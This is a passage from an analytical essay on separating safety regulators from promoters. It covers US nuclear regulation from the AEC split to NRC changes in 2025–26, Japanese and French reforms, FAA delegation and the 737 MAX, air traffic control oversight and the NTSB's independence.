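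The five commissioners, however, still oversaw both promotion and regulation. They made the final licensing decisions and also decided how to divide research money between developing new reactors and testing the safety of existing designs. This mattered more as utilities began ordering reactors several times larger than any in operation. Experts came to fear that if a large reactor lost its cooling water, melted fuel could break through the containment building. Public safety therefore depended heavily on the emergency cooling system, which nobody had tested at anything close to full size.

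The AEC had planned since the early 1960s to build a test reactor in Idaho to study such an accident. The project fell far behind, partly because of weak management and a design change. The safeguards committee and the regulatory staff complained, but the AEC moved money from this and other safety research to the fast breeder reactor. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary tests on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated it electrically, let the cooling water escape through a break and injected the emergency supply. About 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the same break and never reached the core.

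The model differed from a real reactor in so many ways that the result did not prove real systems would fail. The AEC's response did more damage than the result. The agency was seeking White House support for the breeder, and utilities were pressing it for faster licences, so it tried to keep the tests quiet and did not tell even the Joint Committee about them. In June 1971 it issued interim standards before its own task force had finished work. Some scientists in the AEC's own laboratories doubted the standards, and the agency had to hold public hearings that lasted 135 days. The final rule made some small but important changes to the interim standards.

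The AEC's regulatory staff had their own director and building, but they did not control the experiments they needed or when the public heard about the results. They were also overworked. Walker reports that their caseload grew by about 600 per cent between 1965 and 1970, while their numbers grew by about half. Public distrust also had causes other than the AEC's structure. The Vietnam War had made many Americans suspicious of what officials told them, and the AEC was losing arguments about hot water from power plants and about storing waste in a Kansas salt mine. Walker adds that the regulatory staff often imposed requirements that the industry opposed. Outsiders had little reason to give them credit for this, because the agency that vouched for their strictness also promoted nuclear power.

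New leadership did not solve the problem either. James Schlesinger became chairman in 1971. That October, he told an industry meeting that the AEC would no longer fight the industry's political and commercial battles and would act as "a referee serving the public interest". Environmentalists welcomed the speech, but the number of contested licence hearings kept growing.

### The split of 1974

Congress finally divided the AEC for two conflicting reasons. Critics wanted to end the conflict of interest, while President Nixon, facing an oil embargo, wanted a new agency that would concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster. The complaint that independent regulation is too slow therefore dates back to the creation of the independent regulator.

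In *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, the Senate Committee on Government Operations (1974) called the AEC's regulatory division "weak and undernourished" and compared the division's budget with spending on civilian reactor development.

| Fiscal year | Reactor development and regulation combined (million dollars) | Regulation alone (million dollars) | Regulation's share | Nuclear plants, including those planned |
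|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 239 | 9 | 3.8% | 104 |
| 1972 | 287 | 27 | 9.4% | 177 |
| 1974 | 386 | 54 | 14.0% | 247 |
| 1975 (proposed) | 506 | 68 | 13.4% | 297 |

A low share could simply reflect that building an experimental reactor costs far more than checking someone else's. The better evidence of neglect is that the regulatory side had no research programme under its own control. The administration's bill would have kept the regulatory division unchanged under a renamed commission, relying on the promotional agency's staff or outside contractors for safety research. The committee thought this would leave the separation incomplete, so it gave the regulator a research office with its own staff and access to the government's laboratories. It expected the regulator's operating budget to rise from 54.4 million dollars to 125.4 million in a year, with the biggest increases in reactor safety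 and safety research.

President Ford signed the Act on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975 with about 1,970 of the AEC's staff, while some 6,320 went to the new Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). Congress told ERDA to develop every source of energy and tried to stop it from favouring one, so nuclear power no longer had an agency devoted to it alone. ERDA became part of the Department of Energy in October 1977, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) recount in *Atomic Fission*.

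Almost forty years later, the NRC (2014) wrote on its blog that the country had "led the way in ensuring credible oversight" by separating the regulator from the promoter, though the NRC was judging itself. A serious accident had tested the arrangement within five years of the separation.

### What Three Mile Island showed about the split

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators misread what was happening and cut it to a trickle. About half the core melted. The containment building held, and by one estimate only 14 or 15 of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped.

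Separating the two agencies had not changed how the experts thought about accidents. The NRC's staff had come from the AEC and still assumed that a break in a large pipe was the most likely cause of a serious loss of coolant. They had paid little attention to small faults that operators could make worse if they became confused. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had put the reports together and passed on the warning. An independent regulator can still miss such a pattern if it employs no one to look for it.

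The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, reported in October 1979 that some of the AEC's old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC's regulatory practice. It recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator, which suggests that it blamed the way the commissioners ran the agency as well as the agency's origins in the AEC.

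Unlike the AEC's commissioners, though, the NRC's had no reactor programme to protect. In January 1979, two months before the accident, they withdrew their full endorsement of the summary of a study, begun under the AEC, that had rated the risks of nuclear power as very small. After the accident they stopped issuing operating licences for almost a year. They also set up an office to analyse reports from working plants, stationed at least two inspectors at every site and tightened the rules on training operators. Nobody can know what the AEC would have done, but after a worrying test in 1971 it tried to keep licensing on schedule.

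After the pause, the NRC issued a full-power licence in August 1980 and more than forty others over the next nine years. But utilities had stopped ordering new plants in 1978, and by the late 1980s it seemed clear that the long, complicated licensing process was one reason they had not started again.

### The international duty and Japan's reform

The principle behind the American split later became an international obligation. Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty adopted in 1994, requires each member country to set up a regulatory body with adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Under the article's second paragraph, each country must also take appropriate steps to ensure an "effective separation" between the regulator's functions and those of any body concerned with promoting or using nuclear energy.

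The article does not define "effective", require a separate ministry or an independent commission, or set penalties. Governments report on their own compliance, normally every three years, and officials from other member countries question them about it.

Japan joined the Convention at the start but interpreted it loosely. From 2001 its regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between the agency and the rest of the ministry, so an inspector could expect to work for the promoter later. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission in the Cabinet Office, was supposed to check the agency's work. Despite the agency's ties to the ministry, a review team from the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in 2007 that it was effectively independent of the ministry's energy office,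 and suggested that the law could make this clearer.

The agency sometimes promoted nuclear power itself. In July 2011 the utility Chubu Electric disclosed that the agency had asked it to get local people to ask favourable questions at a 2007 public meeting about using recycled plutonium fuel.

By then the tsunami of 11 March 2011 had flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant, knocked out its power and led to three meltdowns. The Japanese parliament's Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, which reported in July 2012, called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It found that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all the plant's electricity. The regulators had told operators they did not need to plan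 for a long blackout, then asked them to write the justification. They also failed to pass on precautions the United States had introduced after the attacks of September 2001, which the commission thought might have prevented the accident.

A separate government inquiry, led by the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, also called for an independent regulator but put more weight on its ability to attract expert staff and respond in an emergency. Moving the safety agency out of the ministry would stop the minister from overruling it, but its inspectors would still need the expertise to notice when TEPCO's engineers were wrong.

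In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and it is attached administratively to the environment ministry. With some exceptions in the first years, the law barred the authority's staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, which removed the career incentive created by the old rotation. In 2014 the authority absorbed the public organisation that had supplied technical assessments to its predecessor. Japan therefore separated the regulator from the promoter but brought the evaluator inside the regulator.

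In November 2024 the new authority rejected an application to restart the second reactor at Tsuruga because the operator could not rule out an active fault beneath it. This was the first rejection under the rules written after Fukushima. However, the government has taken back one important decision. A 2023 law moved the limit on a reactor's working life from the nuclear safety law to electricity law, which the economy ministry administers, so the promoter now decides the maximum age. The law also lets operators exclude some long shutdowns from the sixty-year limit. One of the authority's five commissioners voted against the change. The safety decision remains separate, because the authority still inspects ageing reactors and can refuse to let them run.

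### France merges its evaluator with its regulator

France's recent reform concerned the evaluator. The regulator, ASN, had been independent of ministers since 2006 and made the decisions on nuclear safety. A public institute, IRSN, carried out research and wrote the technical assessments that ASN relied on. IRSN had about 1,700 staff, more than three times as many as ASN. It published its opinions, so anyone could compare its advice with ASN's decisions.

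The government proposed a merger in early 2023. IRSN's staff went on strike and the National Assembly rejected the plan, but the government tried again and parliament gave its final approval in April 2024. The combined authority, ASNR, began work on 1 January 2025.

Supporters' main argument was the amount of work ahead. France planned at least six large new reactors and wanted to keep its old ones running longer. With two bodies, the regulator had to send formal requests to the institute and wait for formal answers, and the two competed for the same few specialists. Supporters could also cite the American and Japanese regulators, which both employed their own technical assessors.

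Opponents feared that experts working for the decision-maker would learn to write assessments that suit its decisions. When the institute and the regulator were separate and disagreed, both positions could appear in public documents. Within a single authority, managers can settle the disagreement before anything is published. Opponents also worried that research could easily be postponed when a licensing deadline was near, because it takes years to produce results.

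The law tries to meet these objections by requiring ASNR's internal rules to distinguish the people responsible for an assessment from those who prepare the decision based on it. This separation resembles the AEC's 1961 division, but the commissioners above both groups at ASNR have no reactors to promote, so the French merger does not bring back a dual mandate. However, it does make it harder for outsiders to see when the regulator has gone against its experts' advice.

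There is little evidence yet that either side was right. By November 2026 ASNR had existed for less than two years, and a major review of a group of reactors can take longer than that, so many of its decisions still rested partly on work that IRSN had done before the merger. Any increase in the speed of reviews will be easy to measure. Checking the opponents' main fear would require counting how often the authority's decisions depart from its own assessments, which is possible only if it publishes both in full.

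### The American regulator since 2025

In the United States the complaint about slowness came from both parties. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the civilian use of nuclear energy. According to Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power, after a 2019 reform law the commissioners took an average of 270 days to vote on policies and rules that staff sent them, although their own procedures allowed 18 to 60. They completed only a fifth of votes on time. Because at least three commissioners must vote before the NRC can act, one member of a short-handed commission could block a decision by not voting.

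President Trump's administration went much further than Congress had. An executive order of February 2025 required the NRC and other independent agencies to submit their regulations to the White House before finalising them. Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May, ordered a reform of the NRC. According to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026), the order set limits of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for licence renewals, and enforced them by restricting the fees the NRC could recover. The NRC therefore loses money as soon as it misses a deadline, but may not discover for decades that it has overlooked a fault.

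In June 2025 the president dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. The law allows removal for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Hanson said he had been given no such reason. Reports soon followed that an official sent to the NRC by the administration's cost-cutting team expected the agency to "rubberstamp" reactor designs that the Department of Energy had already approved.

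That remark caused alarm because the Department of Energy inherited the AEC's promotional work. A second order signed on 23 May directed the department to authorise test reactors under its own legal powers, without an NRC licence, and set a goal of having at least three running by 4 July 2026. For those reactors, one department is again both promoter and safety authority. The Convention on Nuclear Safety covers only civil nuclear power plants, so most of the test reactors probably fall outside Article 8. Developers who want to sell power commercially still need a licence from the NRC.

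A rule that the NRC completed in October 2026 connects the two routes. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that applicants may now reuse analyses and test results from reactors that the Departments of Energy or Defense approved. Supporters called the old process slow and expensive. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, said that some of the data might be classified and that the departments accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it had delegated nothing and would still review every application independently.

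Refusing to reuse good test data would be wasteful, and the NRC's answer is legally sound. In practice, though, that answer depends on staff who can find the mistakes in another department's analysis. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the people the NRC had lost were its "most experienced folks", and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more posts.

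The NRC may also inspect plants less. An internal document proposed cutting yearly inspection hours at existing plants by 40 per cent, according to CNN's *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown* (Nilsen, 2026). Officials said the cut would not affect the inspectors stationed permanently at each plant. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, compared the political pressure on the agency with Japan before Fukushima, where the industry's self-inspections had overlooked safety problems. The comparison fits the inspections better than it fits the agency's legal position, since the NRC is not part of the Department of Energy, whereas Japan's agency was part of its economy ministry.

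Those who see a return to the AEC can also point to the content of the May order. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*, on a proposed rewrite of the licensing and oversight rules in September 2026, describes the order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power, a job Congress took away from the regulator in 1974.

Stein partly defends the other reading. He argues that the NRC was never wholly independent of politicians. Presidents appoint its members and approve its budget, Congress has forced it to withdraw a policy, and past presidents chose commissioners to tighten rules or stop a waste repository. He thinks the independence that matters is from the industry, together with the separate judgement of the agency's staff and safeguards committee. Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, takes a similar line. At an energy conference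 in June, he defended the NRC's autonomy under the motto *'Independence does not mean isolation'*, which Acharya (2026) uses as its title, and said that rising demand for power required regulators to license reactors more quickly.

Stein is right about the history, but the older kinds of influence worked slowly. A president who disliked the NRC's decisions could usually only wait for a commissioner's term to end and appoint someone else. If he can dismiss commissioners at any time, every member has to consider how he will react to the next vote. Deadlines for the commissioners' own votes, or a rule that prevents one member from blocking action by staying silent, would address the delays Stein documents more directly than a power to dismiss commissioners.

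His test also counts against one of the latest changes. On 17 November 2026 the NRC published a rule that confines the safeguards committee, which wrote the 1960 letter, to reviews the agency considers legally required and to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research, and would lose its power to recommend a new rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The committee's chairman supports the change, which the NRC says will direct scarce expertise to the issues that matter most. The expected saving is under $400,000 a year. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

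The deadlines have so far produced quicker decisions. On 9 November the NRC issued a construction permit for four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, within the 18-month limit. August (2026) reports in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump as Democrats Prepare to Take Over Nuclear Oversight*, an article for the conservative news site the Daily Caller, that this was the third advanced reactor project cleared for construction in 2026 and that staff finished the safety review a month early. An NRC spokeswoman credited a small core team of experts and close work with the applicant. These methods may have removed needless delay or made the review less thorough, and the speed of the decision doesn't show which. Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November and from January 2027 will chair the committees that oversee the NRC. The Texas plant needs a second licence before it can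 operate, and Dow has not yet decided whether to build it.

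## Aviation: a regulator that delegates certification and runs air traffic control

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 but did not split up the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA writes safety rules, approves aircraft designs and certifies airlines and pilots. It also employs the controllers who direct air traffic, and it has always had some duty to help aviation grow. It relies on manufacturers' employees for much of the work of approving their aircraft.

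### The duty to promote flying

The U.S. Federal Aviation Act of 1958 required the head of the Federal Aviation Agency to treat five matters as being in the public interest. The first was regulating air commerce in the way that would best promote "its development and safety". The second was promoting, encouraging and developing civil aviation. The others included controlling the use of airspace and running a common air traffic control system for civil and military aircraft. One official was therefore promoter, regulator and operator. The Civil Aeronautics Board remained responsible for fares, routes and accident investigation.

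The promotional duty became a political problem on 11 May 1996, when a ValuJet airliner caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. ValuJet was the kind of young, low-cost airline the government had worked to encourage. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A Call for FAA to Change, From Ground Up*, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña had boasted less than three weeks earlier that his department had certified 39 new jet airlines since early 1993 and had an office to help applicants through the process. The FAA had about 2,500 inspectors for every airline in the country combined and had announced no plans to hire more.

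Some of those inspectors had already found problems at ValuJet. An FAA report in February had suggested that the airline be recertified. The Christian Science Monitor editorial *Questions for the FAA* lists two more drafts from the days before the crash, one noting an unusually high number of safety incidents and the other more than 100 violations. Peña and FAA administrator David Hinson still insisted after the crash that ValuJet was safe. At a U.S. House hearing that summer, one member recalled Hinson telling him so again on 11 June, a week before the FAA grounded the airline.

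Peña then asked Congress to give the FAA "a single primary mission: safety". Government Executive's *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996) reports that the FAA's safety chief, Anthony Broderick, resigned, partly because Hinson was considering separating the certification and inspection work that Broderick ran.

The episode fits the theory that an agency with two jobs neglects the less visible one, but only weakly supports it. The fire started because a maintenance contractor had shipped oxygen generators without making them safe. A regulator with no duty to promote aviation could also have missed this failure if it had too few inspectors for a fast-growing industry.

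### What Congress changed in 1996

Congress responded to Peña in October 1996 with a section headed "Elimination of dual mandate". Congress set out the changes phrase by phrase, and they were less extensive than the heading suggested.

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Priority of safety | No ranking among the agency's aims | Safety and security are "the highest priorities in air commerce" |
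| Aim of regulation | To best promote air commerce's "development and safety" | To best promote safety |
| Civil aviation | Promoting, encouraging and developing it | Encouraging and developing it, including new technology |
| Separate duty on the administrator | To encourage the development of civil aviation and air commerce | To encourage the development of civil aviation and the safety of air commerce |

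The ranking gave the FAA a legal reason to put safety first when its aims conflict. The House had also wanted to remove the promotional language from the administrator's separate duty, but the final text followed the Senate version, which kept that language and added safety to it. The legislators who negotiated the law wrote in the accompanying report that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions, and that they wanted to address "any public perceptions that might exist" of a conflict. In *Statement on Signing the Federal Aviation Reauthorization Act of 1996*, Clinton (1996) presented the law mainly as a measure against terrorism.

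The FAA therefore kept the same staff, divisions and budget, whereas the nuclear regulator had opened in 1975 as a separate organisation with its own research office. The FAA still has a duty to encourage aviation. A copy of the US Code on the website CustomsMobile, last checked in July 2026, has the 1996 wording. Since 1996, Congress has also told the FAA administrator to encourage the building of extra capacity at congested airports.

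### How company engineers act for the regulator

Before an airline can fly a new aircraft model, the FAA must certify that the design meets thousands of detailed requirements. The 1958 Act let the agency delegate examinations and tests to qualified private people, as its predecessors had done for decades.

1. The company submits plans that list the rules its design must meet and the tests or calculations that will show that it does.
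2. The FAA decides which of these findings it will make itself and which it will delegate.
3. For each delegated finding, a company engineer with authority to act for the FAA reviews the evidence and signs that the design complies.
4. FAA staff supervise these engineers, review some of their work and issue the certificate for the whole design.

For many years the FAA chose the engineers individually and supervised them directly, although the manufacturer paid their salaries. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, under which it authorises a company as a whole. The company then selects, appoints and manages the members of a special unit, while the FAA oversees the unit. At Boeing, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 unit members.

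The engineers in such a unit represent the government when they sign a finding, but Boeing decides their pay and promotion. Private auditors chosen by their clients face a similar conflict of interest, though they at least work for a different firm.

The FAA defends delegation mainly by citing cost and expertise. Daniel Elwell, then its acting head, told a Senate hearing in March 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and 1.8 billion dollars to do all the certification work itself. The engineers who design a new flight-control system also understand it better than almost anyone the government could hire. Delegation is hard to reverse because it is so extensive. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that one manufacturer was approving about 90 per cent of the design decisions on its own aircraft.

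Elwell's figure assumes that government engineers would check every detail, down to the seat brackets, which is unnecessary and which few critics have proposed. His estimate doesn't address the harder problem of how many experts the FAA needs to recognise the few dangerous decisions among thousands of routine ones. Congress was meanwhile pushing for more delegation. A law signed on 5 October 2018 required the FAA to delegate fully the functions covered by a company's authorisation, unless it found a safety reason not to.

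Boeing's unit had already shown signs of strain. By 2015 the FAA had 13 open enforcement investigations against Boeing, over problems including badly shaped fasteners and subcontractors' falsified records. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic majority staff, found that some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had been representing Boeing. Under a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million and the unit's two leaders had to stop advocating for the company. The committee's staff considered the sum trivial for a company whose gross profits had exceeded $80 billion over the period when most of the violations occurred.

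### The software on the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA had first certified in 1967. Its engines were larger and sat further forward than those of earlier models, which made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

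On 28 October 2018 a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not record that step in the maintenance log. The next morning MCAS forced the same aircraft's nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

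The FAA had delegated approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS to Boeing's unit without fully understanding the software. Boeing employees had agreed in 2013 to describe MCAS outside the company as an extension of an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring more certification work and pilot training. One of the engineers authorised to act for the FAA agreed with this. Boeing had a large sum at stake because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of a million dollars per aircraft if the MAX needed simulator training.

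In 2016 Boeing changed MCAS so that it could operate at low speeds and move the stabiliser about four times as far as in the original design. FAA test pilots knew about the change, but the Transportation Department's inspector general found that key FAA certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements did not. That year Boeing asked the training officials for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed.

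Boeing also assumed in its safety case that a pilot would react to a false MCAS activation within about four seconds, in line with federal guidance. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds and called the result catastrophic. Several of the authorised engineers knew about the test, but nobody told the FAA. Business Jet Traveler reports that one authorised engineer raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 about MCAS activating repeatedly and about the effects of a faulty sensor. The concerns did not reach the regulator or lead to an adequate design change.

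Under delegation, Boeing therefore still had people able to see the danger, but they reported it to managers who had a schedule to meet. In Laffont and Martimort's bribery model, a second inspector helps because a company cannot buy silence by bribing only one. For much of the MCAS work, the FAA had no second inspector with separate evidence, since its staff saw only what Boeing chose to send them.

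### What the inquiries concluded

The inquiries disagreed about how much to blame delegation. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed "grossly insufficient oversight", which it called the result of regulatory capture. Its investigators also cited a survey of FAA safety staff. Among respondents in the aircraft certification service, 54 per cent thought the agency did not delegate appropriately and 56 per cent thought outside influence was affecting safety. The survey measured opinion after two famous crashes, but the respondents knew the system from the inside.

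A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reached a much milder conclusion in January 2020, finding the certification system sound overall and advising against abandoning delegation. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The House committee's staff replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulations were at fault.

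In a third review, experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft unsafe, provided the regulator is closely enough involved. They found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's approach was adequate. Separate groups in the agency had each received fragments of information, so no one could easily see what the whole system did. This explanation fits the evidence best, because it accounts for both the authorised engineers who kept quiet and the FAA test pilots who knew about the redesign when their colleagues did not.

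Delegation cannot explain why the MAX kept flying between the two crashes, because the FAA had the evidence and made that decision itself. In December 2018 FAA analysts estimated that, without a change to MCAS, the MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after most other major regulators had done so.

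### New limits on delegation

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command, along with other safety-critical information. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. It must also approve each new member of a company's certification unit, and those members can speak directly to FAA staff. A manager who interferes with their work faces a civil penalty.

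These rules deal fairly directly with what went wrong over MCAS, but they leave the engineers on Boeing's payroll. An expert panel that Congress required in the same Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had made retaliation less likely, but that managers could still punish the unit's members through their salaries or their place on a layoff list.

The FAA also took back some work on its own initiative. It has to certify that each finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, and Boeing's unit used to issue these certificates. The FAA took over the job for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after finding production faults. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts, and the FAA limited how many MAX aircraft Boeing could build each month. From 29 September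 2025 it let Boeing issue certificates for both models again, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. The FAA can now compare the two sets of inspections, and faults found only in its own weeks would be a warning that Boeing's unit may be missing them.

### Operating air traffic control and overseeing it

The FAA operates air traffic control itself. Its Air Traffic Organization, which began work in 2004, employs the controllers, designs routes and maintains the radar. Since 2005, a much smaller office in the agency's aviation safety branch has overseen that organization. The two have separate managers, but both ultimately report to the FAA administrator, so the separation is functional.

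The oversight office can require the controllers' organisation to correct a fault, but it lacks some of the tools that the FAA uses against airlines. A fine would only move money within one agency, and nobody can suspend the licence of the country's only provider. The administrator also answers to Congress for both delays and safety margins, and passengers notice delays every day but rarely see a safety margin until it fails. Keeping regulation and air traffic control in one agency also has advantages. Rule-makers and controllers can exchange data without a contract, and rule-makers can ask controllers whether a rule about spacing aircraft works.

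Canada chose structural separation. On 1 November 1996 Transport Canada, the government's transport department, sold the air traffic system to NAV CANADA, a private company with no shareholders, for 1.5 billion Canadian dollars, but kept the job of regulating its safety. Airlines, the government, trade unions and private aircraft owners choose most of NAV CANADA's directors, and fees from aircraft operators fund it. The main motive for the sale was financial. The government was short of money, so it had frozen controllers' pay and was struggling to buy new equipment.

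Canada's regulator can now treat the air traffic service, NAV CANADA, much like an airline. But NAV CANADA depends on traffic for its income. When air traffic collapsed during the pandemic in 2020, it raised its fees by nearly 30 per cent and cut hundreds of jobs, and staff shortages caused delays for years afterwards. In 2005 the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, examined Canada and four other countries that had made similar changes and found that safety had stayed the same or improved. Collisions are so rare that such data can hardly show that separation made flying safer, though they can rule out a disastrous effect.

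European law required separation, but not such a complete break. A 2004 European Union regulation required each member state's supervisory authority to be independent of the companies or agencies that provide air traffic services, through separation "at the functional level at least". An arrangement like the FAA's, with two divisions in one body, could arguably meet that minimum. A 2024 regulation set stricter requirements for independence in organisation and decisions. Separation could also be gradual, as it was in Britain. In 1996 the Christian Science Monitor listed Britain among the countries that had already split their agencies' roles, but the British regulator owned the air traffic service until 2001.

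Moving air traffic control into a separate company does not prevent unsafe practices either. Switzerland had already moved its controllers into a company, Skyguide, when two aircraft under Skyguide's control collided over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, killing 71 people. Investigators found that Skyguide's managers had for years tolerated leaving one controller to work alone at night.

### The collision near Washington

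On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, adopted its findings a year later and published its final report on 17 February 2026.

The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to systemic failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army. The board's statement of probable cause lists the FAA's failures first. The agency had put a helicopter route close to a runway approach, failed to review its routes and the available data regularly, and failed to act on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. Controllers had also relied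 too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other, which the board linked to the wish to keep traffic moving.

In one incident before the collision, an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing. This led to a working group on helicopters at the airport, which advised moving or removing the helicopter route known as Route 4. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. Early in its investigation, the NTSB counted 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. On 85 of those occasions, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

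A regulator that finds an airline ignoring such figures can order it to stop. Here the agency that held the data had also drawn the route and benefited from the traffic it allowed, and its internal oversight did not get the route changed. Investigators also had trouble getting the figures. In the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, an account of the board's January meeting, an investigator says that a request for detailed data on collision risks had to go to the Air Traffic Organization, which declined, saying it was worried about duplicating work.

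Separating regulation from air traffic control might not have prevented the collision. AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists other contributing factors, including a blocked radio message, a helicopter flying above its published altitude and the limits of both aircraft's collision-avoidance equipment. Axios' *D.C. helicopter, jet collision fueled by array of failures, NTSB say* (2026) notes that each factor might have been harmless by itself. An outside regulator would also have needed to obtain the near-miss data and notice the pattern, although it would have had no route of its own to defend.

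### An investigator with no power to regulate

American accident investigators once worked in the same department as the regulator. When Congress created the Department of Transportation in 1966, it put the new NTSB there for administrative purposes, alongside the FAA. The board could publish its own conclusions but relied on the department for money and support.

An accident investigator can correctly identify a hazard without getting it fixed, as happened with the DC-10's cargo door. In June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 burst open over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor collapsed and damaged the controls, but the crew landed the plane. The NTSB recommended changes to the door's lock and to the floor. The FAA's head instead agreed informally with the manufacturer that it would ask airlines to modify the door, and the FAA issued no binding order. In March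 1974 the same kind of door came open on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died.

Congress took the board out of the department in a law that took effect in April 1975. Senators had also complained that the Nixon White House was interfering in the board's appointments. The law's stated reason was that the board must judge other agencies' rules and practices and may have to criticise their officials. Congress declared that no agency could do that properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from the rest of the government.

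Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the board, describes its task in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) as establishing the facts and the cause or probable cause of accidents. The board can't ground an aircraft, fine an airline or rewrite a rule, and this has some advantages. It never approved the design or route under investigation, so it can name the regulator's decision as a cause without condemning its own work. It can recommend a measure because it would save lives, and leave the regulator to decide whether the cost is reasonable. Because the board can't punish people and courts can't use its conclusions in claims for damages, witnesses have somewhat less reason to hide their mistakes.

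After the first two 737 MAX accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board questioned the FAA's guidance as well as Boeing's software. In September 2019 it advised the FAA to stop assuming that pilots facing several alarms at once would respond as quickly as they do to a single fault. FAA investigators could have reached the same view, but they would have had to admit that their own agency had certified aircraft on a doubtful assumption for years.

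The board also has weaknesses. It is too small to employ a specialist on every aircraft, so it relies on manufacturers, airlines and the FAA to lend experts to its investigations. Its members are also vulnerable to the same political pressure as nuclear commissioners. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

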